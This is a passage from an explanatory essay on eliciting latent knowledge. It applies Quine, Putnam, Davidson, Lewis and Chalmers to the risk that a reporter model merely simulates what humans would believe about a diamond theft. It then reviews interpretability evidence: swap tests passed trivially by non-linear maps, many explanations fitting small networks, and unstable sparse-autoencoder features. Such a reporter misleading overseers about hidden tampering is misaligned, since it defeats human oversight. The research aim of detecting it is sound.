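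Both arguments also need the premise that there is nothing else for a translation to be right about. In a later passage that appears in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine says there is no fact about whether two expressions are alike in meaning beyond what people's dispositions to speak would settle.

This premise separates his claims from ordinary *underdetermination*, where there is a fact about which theory is true but the evidence doesn't settle it. For example, two theories might give the universe different geometries and compensate with different assumptions about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains Quine's view in terms of physical facts. Only one of the two theories fits the actual physical state of the world, even if nobody can find out which, whereas two conflicting translations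 can both fit all the physical facts.

Choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator starts as a problem of underdetermination. Both reporters fit the training answers, but whether the diamond is in the vault is a matter of fact, and one of them gets it wrong.

### Chomsky's and Evans's objections

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that the indeterminacy of translation is just the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence. Every science goes beyond its evidence, and physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation would remain indeterminate even if we knew every fact about nature. But this reply assumes that facts about how speakers' minds work can't settle what the speakers mean, and Chomsky had no reason to accept that. Yoes describes a similar objection that "meaning" could be a theoretical term like those in other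 sciences, and that Quine's result is unsurprising if we assume from the start that only behaviour counts.

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that the rival translations explain speech less well. Suppose people agree to "white gavagai" only when a whole rabbit is white. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they should also agree when a brown rabbit has a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. Quine could translate "white" as "part of a white animal" instead, but that translation has to work for white huts and white clouds too. Evans wanted a theory that explains how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, and translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" gives a much simpler one.

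Quine had already granted that linguists prefer to pair short words with conspicuous whole objects, but he regarded this as a practical rule, not a law about how people speak. Evans's argument is stronger if his theory describes a real mechanism in the speakers. A field linguist can't check whether it does, but someone studying a neural network sometimes can.

### Putnam's permutation

Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, gave a mathematical argument that reference is open. Suppose a language has three names and one predicate, and the world contains a diamond, a camera and a lamp. The diamond and the camera are in the vault, and the lamp is outside. We can reassign the names and adjust the predicate to match:

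| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The diamond" | The diamond | The lamp |
| "The camera" | The camera | The diamond |
| "The lamp" | The lamp | The camera |
| "Is in the vault" | True of the diamond and the camera | True of the lamp and the diamond |

"The diamond is in the vault" is still true, because "the diamond" now names the lamp and the adjusted predicate applies to the lamp. "The lamp is in the vault" is still false, because "the lamp" now names the camera and the adjusted predicate doesn't apply to the camera. "Exactly two things are in the vault" is true under both interpretations.

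This works in general. Let π(x) be the object that replaces x. A name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and the adjusted predicate is true of π(x) exactly when the old one was true of x. Every simple sentence then keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every".

The truth values also stay the same when things move, if we define the adjusted predicate as true of the lamp exactly when the diamond is in the vault. If a thief takes the diamond, the predicate stops being true of the lamp, even though nobody has touched it.

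This kind of indeterminacy is harmless for ELK, because under both interpretations the right answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" is "yes" exactly when the diamond is in the vault. The owner needs correct answers to whole questions, so it doesn't matter to her which object we assign to each word. An interpretation becomes dangerous when it preserves the truth values of sentences people can check but changes those of other sentences.

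### Why it is cheap to make the teacher's answers true

Dangerous interpretations are easy to find when training searches for any way of reading the predictor's internal states that makes the teacher's answers true. Logicians call truth under a chosen interpretation *model-theoretic truth*. It is easy to achieve in a large system because the system allows an enormous number of interpretations.

Suppose the predictor can be in 1,000 states, and the training scenes cover 900 of them. A reading of "the diamond is in the vault" labels each state "true" or "false". The teacher's answers fix 900 of the labels and leave the other 100 free, so 2¹⁰⁰ readings (about 10³⁰) make all the teacher's answers true. Only one of these readings labels the other 100 states correctly.

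Asking the teacher more questions helps only if the new answers don't already follow from the old ones. An interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes their logical consequences true. If a scrambled interpretation makes both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera works" true, it will also pass a test on "the diamond is in the vault and the camera works".

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore work out what the teacher would say, then search for an interpretation of the predictor's states that makes it true. The reporter would look like a translator, because it would have a dictionary from English to the predictor's states, but it would repeat every mistake a human simulator makes.

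This argument shows that we can't define an honest reporter as one whose answers are true under some interpretation. It doesn't show that training will select a scrambled reading. Most of the 2¹⁰⁰ readings have no pattern, so a penalty on long descriptions would eliminate nearly all of them. But the human simulator does have a pattern, and the penalty can favour it over the direct translator.

### Charity

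Philosophers have proposed other constraints on interpretation. Many come from work on *radical interpretation*, the task of working out what someone believes and means without any prior knowledge of their language or concepts. This is difficult because what a speaker says depends on both what they believe and what their words mean. If a speaker says "Gavagai" when a hare runs past, the word might mean "hare", or it might mean "rabbit" and the speaker mistook the hare for one.

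Donald Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Since the interpreter has to judge what is true, in practice they look for an interpretation that makes the speaker mostly agree with them. Quine used a similar rule. He thought that if a translation makes someone say something absurd, the translation is probably bad.

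This rule can fail badly when applied to a reporter. Whenever a thief has fooled people, the human simulator interprets the predictor as agreeing with them and the direct translator doesn't, so maximizing agreement selects the human simulator. Quine's rule has a similar effect, because "The diamond is gone" sounds absurd to someone watching footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and by that rule she should suspect the translation.

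Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that charity only needs to apply to the right questions. Someone learning a new language should assume that its speakers know whether it is raining, without assuming that they are right about monetary policy. Limiting charity in this way makes it much safer. But if we apply it only to scenes that people understand, both reporters agree with people every time, so charity gives us no way to choose between them.

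### Lewis's constraints

In his 1974 paper on radical interpretation, David Lewis used a different kind of charity. His interpreter attributes to someone the beliefs they ought to have given their evidence and training, including mistakes we would have made in their place. This version allows a predictor to disagree with people, because its training differs from any person's. If its evidence supports the conclusion that a theft occurred, the interpreter should conclude that it represents a theft.

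A standard of reasonableness requires the interpreter to know what the evidence supports, which people can't work out for themselves in the hard cases. Herrmann and Levinstein decided against using this standard for language models partly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

Lewis also required a subject's beliefs and desires to make sense of what it does. More than one combination can do this, since someone who goes out in the rain without an umbrella may expect the rain to stop or may enjoy getting wet. Developers have more to go on with a predictor because they know more about its task. If its task is to forecast footage accurately and it leaves out the flicker of the room's lamps, the omission makes sense if it represents a screen in front of the camera. The human simulator's answer, "there is nothing in front of the camera", doesn't explain the missing flicker.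 This constraint therefore counts against the human simulator, but only if developers can discover that the predictor's accuracy depends on leaving out the flicker.

In the 1980s Lewis replied to Putnam by adding a further constraint. He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, in that they mark real similarities between things. Mass and electric charge are highly natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in such terms. When several interpretations fit equally well, the correct one uses more natural properties than the others. Putnam's adjusted predicate is not very natural, because whether it is true of the lamp depends on where the diamond is.

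To apply this to a reporter, we could penalize interpretations whose categories have long definitions in terms of fundamental physics. "Diamond" would get a small penalty, since a diamond is carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. The penalty would be larger for "looks like a diamond to people", as we want, because that definition has to describe human eyes and brains. However, "robber" also has a long definition that involves human minds, so the same penalty would count against some of the concepts the owner cares about.

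It would also be hard to apply, because developers can't easily measure how long a definition is when written in terms of physics. They could measure its length in the predictor's own variables, but that is the usual penalty on long descriptions, which can select the human simulator.

Asking the reporter to confirm that it uses natural categories wouldn't help either. Putnam made a similar point about adding sentences to a theory, since we can reinterpret those sentences too. A reporter with a scrambled dictionary could output "by 'diamond' I mean diamond", and that sentence could be true under its dictionary. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to actually use natural properties, whatever anyone says about it. For a reporter, this means the penalty has to affect training directly.

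### Access to every internal state

Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour. Lewis instead asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis didn't think anyone could do this in real life, because nobody knows all the facts about a person's brain. Chalmers points out that the problem is much more realistic for an AI system, because developers can record the network's weights and activations and see what it does under many conditions.

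One of Quine's two replies to the suggestion that we look inside the speaker's brain was that it would be inappropriate "even if feasible", because the linguist wants to know how a community uses its words, and the wiring of one person's brain is irrelevant to that. This objection doesn't apply to ELK, because a predictor doesn't belong to a community of speakers and its owner wants to know what that particular predictor represents.

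His other reply concerns fluent bilinguals. Quine grants that a bilingual's own way of matching the two languages may correspond to something in the nervous system. But another bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language in exactly the same way, so finding one person's dictionary wouldn't make it the correct one. Critics can ask why facts about the brain, or about what causes people to use a word, shouldn't count. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* mentions both kinds of fact and adds that anyone who insists that no physical fact could settle what a word applies to should consider whether the idea makes sense at all.

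Both sides may be right about different cases. Suppose a network forecasts which animals will come out from behind a hedge, and keeps a separate record for each. If deleting one record removes a whole rabbit from the forecast, the records track whole rabbits. If it removes only an ear, they track parts. Behaviour alone might never have revealed this difference. But somebody could still say that each record stands for the current stage of a rabbit, and no experiment on the network would refute that description. Choosing that description also doesn't change how many rabbits the network forecasts.

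Access to the network can therefore eliminate interpretations that disagree about how it computes its forecasts. It can't eliminate interpretations that only redescribe the same computation, and many of those give the owner the same answers. (This assumes that we can say which computation the network is carrying out, and there are formal results in which several algorithms fit one network equally well.)

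Quine's claim about whole sentences could still matter, since it allows two translations of a sentence to differ in truth value. But he expected the biggest differences in theoretical sentences, like the one about neutrinos, and said translations can differ less when a sentence has firm links to observation. "The diamond is in the vault" has very firm links to observation, and so do most of ARC's crisp questions.

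The hardest case is a fake that no inspection could detect, such as one protected by tiny machines that alter the result of every test. Quine would accept that there is a physical fact about what is on the pedestal. At most, he could say that people's use of the word "diamond" doesn't settle whether it covers a fake like this. That seems wrong for most speakers, who would say that an undetectable fake is still a fake. The indeterminacy of translation therefore gives little reason to think that questions about the diamond lack a correct answer. It is a more serious problem for questions about things that the predictor represents but people have never thought about.

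### What would count as a belief in a language model

Philosophers have recently asked similar questions about language models. Chalmers argues that researchers should look for a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. His proposed test is a *thought log*, a running list of these states. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgment, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. He allows that a system can have such states without having a mind, as a thermostat can represent the current temperature and have a different temperature as its goal.

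Building such a log requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two widely used kinds of principle. *Information* principles base a state's meaning on what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. *Use* principles base it on how the state affects later processing and behaviour. He notes that information principles work less well for abstract concepts, and that use principles often leave more than one meaning possible.

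In the vault example, information also isn't enough to determine whether the predictor's state represents the diamond or its picture, because the two vary together as long as the camera works. We would have to look at how the predictor uses the state, for example whether it uses it to predict what a thief will have in his pack.

Many philosophers also think that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. In Putnam's example, people on a distant planet use the word "water" to refer to their local liquid, which looks like water but has a different chemical composition. A reporter that reads only the network might miss such differences. Chalmers suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" is usually enough. The wording matters in the vault example, because "the sparkly thing on the pedestal" fits a fake and "the thing the owner put on the pedestal"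 doesn't.

Herrmann and Levinstein are more specific about what researchers should look for inside a language model. Methods for finding out what people believe often rely on payment. For example, if someone reports a probability of x for a claim, an experimenter could pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. She then expects to earn the most by reporting her true probability. A language model can't receive money. Somebody also has to check the claim afterwards, so the method wouldn't help us find out whether a diamond is still there when the camera watching it has been hacked.

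They propose four standards instead, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

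Accuracy alone isn't enough. In earlier work they tested probes that had scored well on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

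Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1. However, "most Westerners believe this" can be roughly as coherent as "this is true", so a coherence test may not distinguish them.

The human simulator shows how important the use criterion is. It is accurate wherever people are, roughly as coherent as they are, and uniform, because it applies the same procedure to every subject. But if the vault's predictor contains no model of people, the human simulator's conclusions exist only in the reporter, and the predictor doesn't use them to make its forecasts.

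Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing the representation and watching what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief.

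The test is less decisive for language models than for the vault's predictor. A model trained on text written by people is likely to represent what people believe, because that helps it predict what they will write. Changing that representation would therefore change its output too. Tasks where success depends on the facts themselves, such as writing a program that has to run correctly, would be more informative. If changing a representation affects only how the model describes people's opinions, and its programs work as well as before, that representation is probably its model of what people believe.

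## How many algorithms one network can be said to implement

Researchers can try to find out what a representation stands for by changing it and watching what the network does. A single variable may involve thousands of activations, so they need a map that specifies which changes to the activations alter that variable and leave the others alone. If any map is allowed, almost any network will pass the test for almost any algorithm that performs the same task.

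### Putnam's rock

Philosophers found a version of this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that the mathematical theory of computation leaves this question open because it deals with abstract machines.

In 1988 Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states by fixed rules. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can therefore label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after noon "A", and its states in the minutes between "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. According to Shagrir's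 *Computation Implementation Cognition*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this labelling only describes what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, the rock must go to B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never arose. If a passing truck had shaken the rock at 12:03, its next state might not have been labelled "B". An automaton with inputs must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes this reply as part of a debate about whether minds are computations. For ELK, Chalmers's requirement is clearly right, since the owner wants a reporter that would have answered differently if a thief had come.

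But Chalmers found that his demand was still too weak. A system that records all its inputs is in a different state after every sequence of inputs, so we can label each state with the state an automaton would have reached after the same inputs. If the system also has a dial with enough settings to stand for any states left over, it implements every automaton that has the same inputs and outputs. For example, such a system that always outputs zero would count as running a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way.

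Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components, and required a separate region of the physical system for each component. The components must also behave correctly in new combinations. Copying the record of inputs into every region doesn't achieve this, because a region's next state usually has to depend on the other regions too. Chalmers admits that his definition still wrongly accepts a system in which each region stores the full previous state of all the regions. But no real object could work that way, because with three regions it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger.

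### Swapping parts of a computation

Researchers who study neural networks use a similar standard called *causal abstraction*. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing the parts of the network that match the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as changing the variables themselves. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory. Its main test is the *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another.

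Suppose a network receives four numbers and says whether two comparisons agree: whether the first pair is equal, and whether the second pair is equal. A natural algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether they match. We suspect that one neuron holds the result for the first pair, so we record its value on the input 1, 2, 4, 4 and insert it while the network processes 1, 1, 2, 3. The algorithm predicts the following:

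| Input | First pair equal? | Second pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, with the first comparison from the other input | No | No | Yes |

If the network's output changes to "yes", it matches the algorithm's prediction for this swap. A rival algorithm might treat the neuron as storing a copy of the first number. That number is 1 in both inputs, so the rival predicts that the swap will change nothing, and a "yes" is evidence against it. The share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that for large networks researchers usually aim only for an approximate match.

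*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under swaps doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition therefore gives each variable its own group of neurons, much as Chalmers gave each component its own region, but this is often too strict. For example, let P be 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise, and let Q do the same for the second pair. A network might have one neuron that holds u = P + Q and another that holds v = P − Q. Since u is 1 for both the first input and the second, swapping it has no effect.

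We can instead convert the activations to P = (u + v)/2 and Q = (u − v)/2, swap P, and convert back. Researchers call a reversible conversion like this an *alignment map*. This one is linear because it uses only weighted sums. Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one with gradient descent so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

### What a powerful enough map can do

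Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that does the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
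- In every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The second assumption has the same role in the proof as Chalmers's record of inputs. Suppose we number the inputs and want one coordinate of the map to stand for some variable in the algorithm. The map can send the activations for input 5 to the coordinates (5, 5) and those for input 8 to (8, 8). Either coordinate then identifies the whole input, so we can work out the variable's value from the first coordinate.

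If we take the first coordinate from input 8 and insert it into input 5, we get (8, 5), which no input produces. The map has to convert this pair back into activations, but we can define it to give any activations we like, including ones that make the network's output match the algorithm's. If we do this for every swap, the outputs match because of how we defined the map, so the swaps give no evidence about how the network works.

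The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, so a single coordinate can distinguish infinitely many inputs. A 16-bit activation can take at most 65,536 values, so no actual network can match this construction exactly. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps on actual networks.

Sutter and colleagues used a small network that was over 99 per cent accurate on the task with two comparisons, where each "number" was a list of four numbers. Linear maps located the comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. A more powerful, non-linear map scored almost perfectly in every layer. It also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. But it scored only about 50 per cent for the algorithm that copies the first item, which they attribute to the map's limited capacity.

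They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical text, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. A non-linear map scored 100 per cent on untrained models, which can't do the task. For the largest model, a powerful map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

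For ELK, an unrestricted swap test therefore can't establish that a predictor tracks the diamond. Suppose one algorithm tracks the real diamond and any tampering, and works out the footage from both, while another tracks only what the camera will show. If both produce the predictor's forecasts, then under the theorem's assumptions, each algorithm has a map under which the predictor implements it.

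### Counting explanations of small networks

Even with simple maps, several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each input being 1 alone.

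The team first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logical steps consistent with the network's computation, and found about 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. Then they started with two candidate algorithms instead, and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps under swaps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

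As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts fell as the number of functions a network had to compute at once increased, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

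These are tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not appear in large language models, though they think somebody would have to show why. The counts also overstate the difficulty for ELK because, as with Putnam's permutations, rival explanations matter for a reporter only if they lead to different answers about the world. Two explanations may differ only in which neurons they include. Even if they differ on whether the network computes "both inputs are 1", they lead to the same answer about whether both inputs are 1.

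### Choosing how powerful the map may be

A weak map can miss information that the network uses, such as the line-length count that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve, but a strong map can itself supply the answer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. They are inclined to trust the linear map more in the Pythia experiment because its score followed the model's ability, but they can't justify this formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

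Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps combine features with no causal connection to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more powerful maps when simple ones fail, because the real variable might be present in a non-linear form.

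Researchers who use probes faced the same choice earlier. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, comparing its accuracy with its complexity, and penalizing long descriptions. All three methods could also apply to alignment maps. An untrained network is a useful comparison too, because a map that works equally well on it reveals little about what training produced. But a limit on complexity could exclude the direct translator if the correct translation is long. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't identify a single explanation in their experiments.

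Testing the map on new inputs is more promising. The Pythia maps scored much lower on names absent from their training data, which suggests that they had memorized something about the names they were trained on. A test like this can expose a map that works as a lookup table, but not a human simulator, because its general method carries over to new scenes.

Stricter causal tests might help. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should cover the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving out any part. Chalmers had considered requiring a uniform mechanism behind each step, which would rule out a map that treats every swap as a special case, but he didn't work out the details. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) revisits his proposal in light of the new theorem and examines whether stronger triviality arguments could defeat it.

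A predictor also allows a test that is hard to run on a network with a single output. We could train a simple map using only the effect of "the diamond is gone" on the vault's camera, then check how the same swap changes other forecasts, such as footage from a shop where the thief tries to sell the diamond. If the map has found only the picture of the diamond, the forecast for the shop shouldn't change. The test works only if the theft affects something else that the predictor forecasts, and if the map isn't powerful enough to produce those other effects itself.

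## Feature splitting and whether networks have basic units

A swap test starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for its variables inside the network. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders instead train the dictionary first and then try to work out what each entry represents. If networks consist of a fixed set of basic units and this method finds them, a direct translator might be fairly simple to write, because each human concept would correspond to one unit or a few. Several experiments cast doubt on this, though some of their findings come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

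### Superposition and the autoencoder's loss

Single neurons are poor candidates for basic units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap.

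Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring the activations along its direction gives 1, and along either of the other directions gives −0.5. If we treat negative results as zero, we recover the right feature. But if all three features are equally active, they cancel out and both activations are zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

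A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions by rewriting the activations as a sum:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the network's activations on some input, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Each dᵢ is the direction of one dictionary entry and has length 1. The strength fᵢ(x) is how active that entry is, which is never negative, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule that computes the strengths, in order to reduce

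loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the sum of squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which favours few active entries, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some later versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of active entries.

Neither term depends on human concepts or on how the network later uses its activations. Researchers hope that entries with a low loss will also be the ones the network uses, but a low loss doesn't guarantee this.

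### Why larger dictionaries split broad features

Suppose a network represents "shape", "square" and "triangle" as three perpendicular directions of length 1. A picture of a square produces the activations shape + square, and a picture of a triangle produces shape + triangle. Half the pictures are of each kind, and b is zero. We can compare three dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Entries active on a square | Reconstruction error | Total strength |
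|---|---|---|---|
| One entry: shape plus the average of square and triangle | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Two entries: "shape + square" and "shape + triangle" | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Three entries: shape, square and triangle | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With room for only one entry, the autoencoder learns something like "shape". With room for two, it does better by replacing that entry with two narrow ones, unless λ is very large. It would learn the same two even with room for three, because they reconstruct every picture perfectly with less total strength than separate entries for shape, square and triangle. The dictionary then has no entry for "shape", although the network still has a direction for it.

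Unrelated features can merge for the same reason. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary has nine entries, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

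Bricken and colleagues had already seen splitting in a real network. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 entries on the same activations. The smallest had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The next had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The largest had many more base64 entries.

These distinctions affect the network's predictions. It processes text in chunks, and neighbouring digits always share a chunk, so one chunk of digits never directly follows another. The entry for digits therefore makes digits less likely to come next. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return a set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarize them. But narrow entries could also combine a few more basic features, as "shape + square" does.

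### When a general entry falls silent

If the data also includes pictures of irregular shapes, which produce the shape direction alone, the dictionary needs an entry for them. The total strength of its entries is lowest when this one is active only for irregular shapes, and squares and triangles are represented by their own entries. Someone who saw the new entry respond to a hundred irregular shapes might label it "shape", then wrongly conclude that a picture of a square contains no shape because the entry is inactive.

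Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. In a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found an entry that seemed to detect words starting with S. It responded to most such words but not to "short", which activated an entry of its own. The "short" entry was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main entry, but about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction.

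They then tested which part of the "short" entry the model was using. Switching the entry off greatly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but the effect was no longer significant if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry. So the model used much the same direction for the first letter of "short" as for other words, but in the dictionary that direction was part of the "short" entry.

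They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main entry doesn't activate at all and a single other entry activates in its place.

### Comparing dictionaries with each other

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if the set is unique and complete and its units don't divide further. To test for completeness, they moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. They compared entries by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

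One comparison used dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries for the language model GPT-2 Small. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries (43 per cent) had a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one. Adding these entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, because they supplied information it lacked. One such entry, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Adding the remaining entries tended to make the reconstructions worse, because they repeated information already there. Using them to replace the similar entries in the smaller dictionary could improve the result.

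"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether entries divide further by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in one of its larger dictionaries. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 entries of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the entry for Albert Einstein from parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

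The meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. This is good evidence that entries share components, but it doesn't show that the Einstein entry can be fully broken down into such components. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

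Dictionaries of the same size aren't unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They matched entries between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its direction and the weights that detect it both matched the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

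Dictionaries for the language model Llama 3 8B had 131,072 entries each and shared only 30 per cent of them. Those for the much smaller Pythia 160M had about 32,000 entries each and shared 42 per cent. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise.

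Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty above agreed more often than those with a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries had found over 90 per cent agreement. Training for longer increased the overlap, and enlarging the dictionary reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses.

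### Learning several levels at once

One response is to change the autoencoder's training objective. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first 2,048 entries, the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536, so each smaller dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations without the later entries.

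In the shape example, suppose the first entry is trained to work as well as possible without the others. It has to represent both squares and triangles, so it learns shape plus the average of the two. Later entries add whatever distinguishes a square from a triangle. The first entry stays active for both, so each picture activates two entries instead of one.

On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active entries per chunk of text, the nested dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for comparable ordinary ones. They needed one entry on average to identify a first letter, while the ordinary ones needed three. But the nested dictionaries accounted for slightly less of the variation in the activations (70 per cent instead of 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues argue that the faults of large dictionaries therefore come from the training objective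 and are not a fundamental limit.

That is convincing for absorption but less so for uniqueness. Researchers choose the nested sizes, and different sizes could move the boundary between broad and narrow entries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nested objective doesn't guarantee the same features will recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

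### Features that curve

Some features may not be straight directions. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work on a group of GPT-2 entries whose reconstructions for weekday names form a loop. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features can't be reduced to straight directions, autoencoders with different starting weights might break them into straight pieces in different ways.

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle with a radius of 1, and a dictionary uses one entry at a time to reconstruct it. With k evenly spaced directions, the error is greatest for times halfway between two of them, where it equals

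sin²(π/k)

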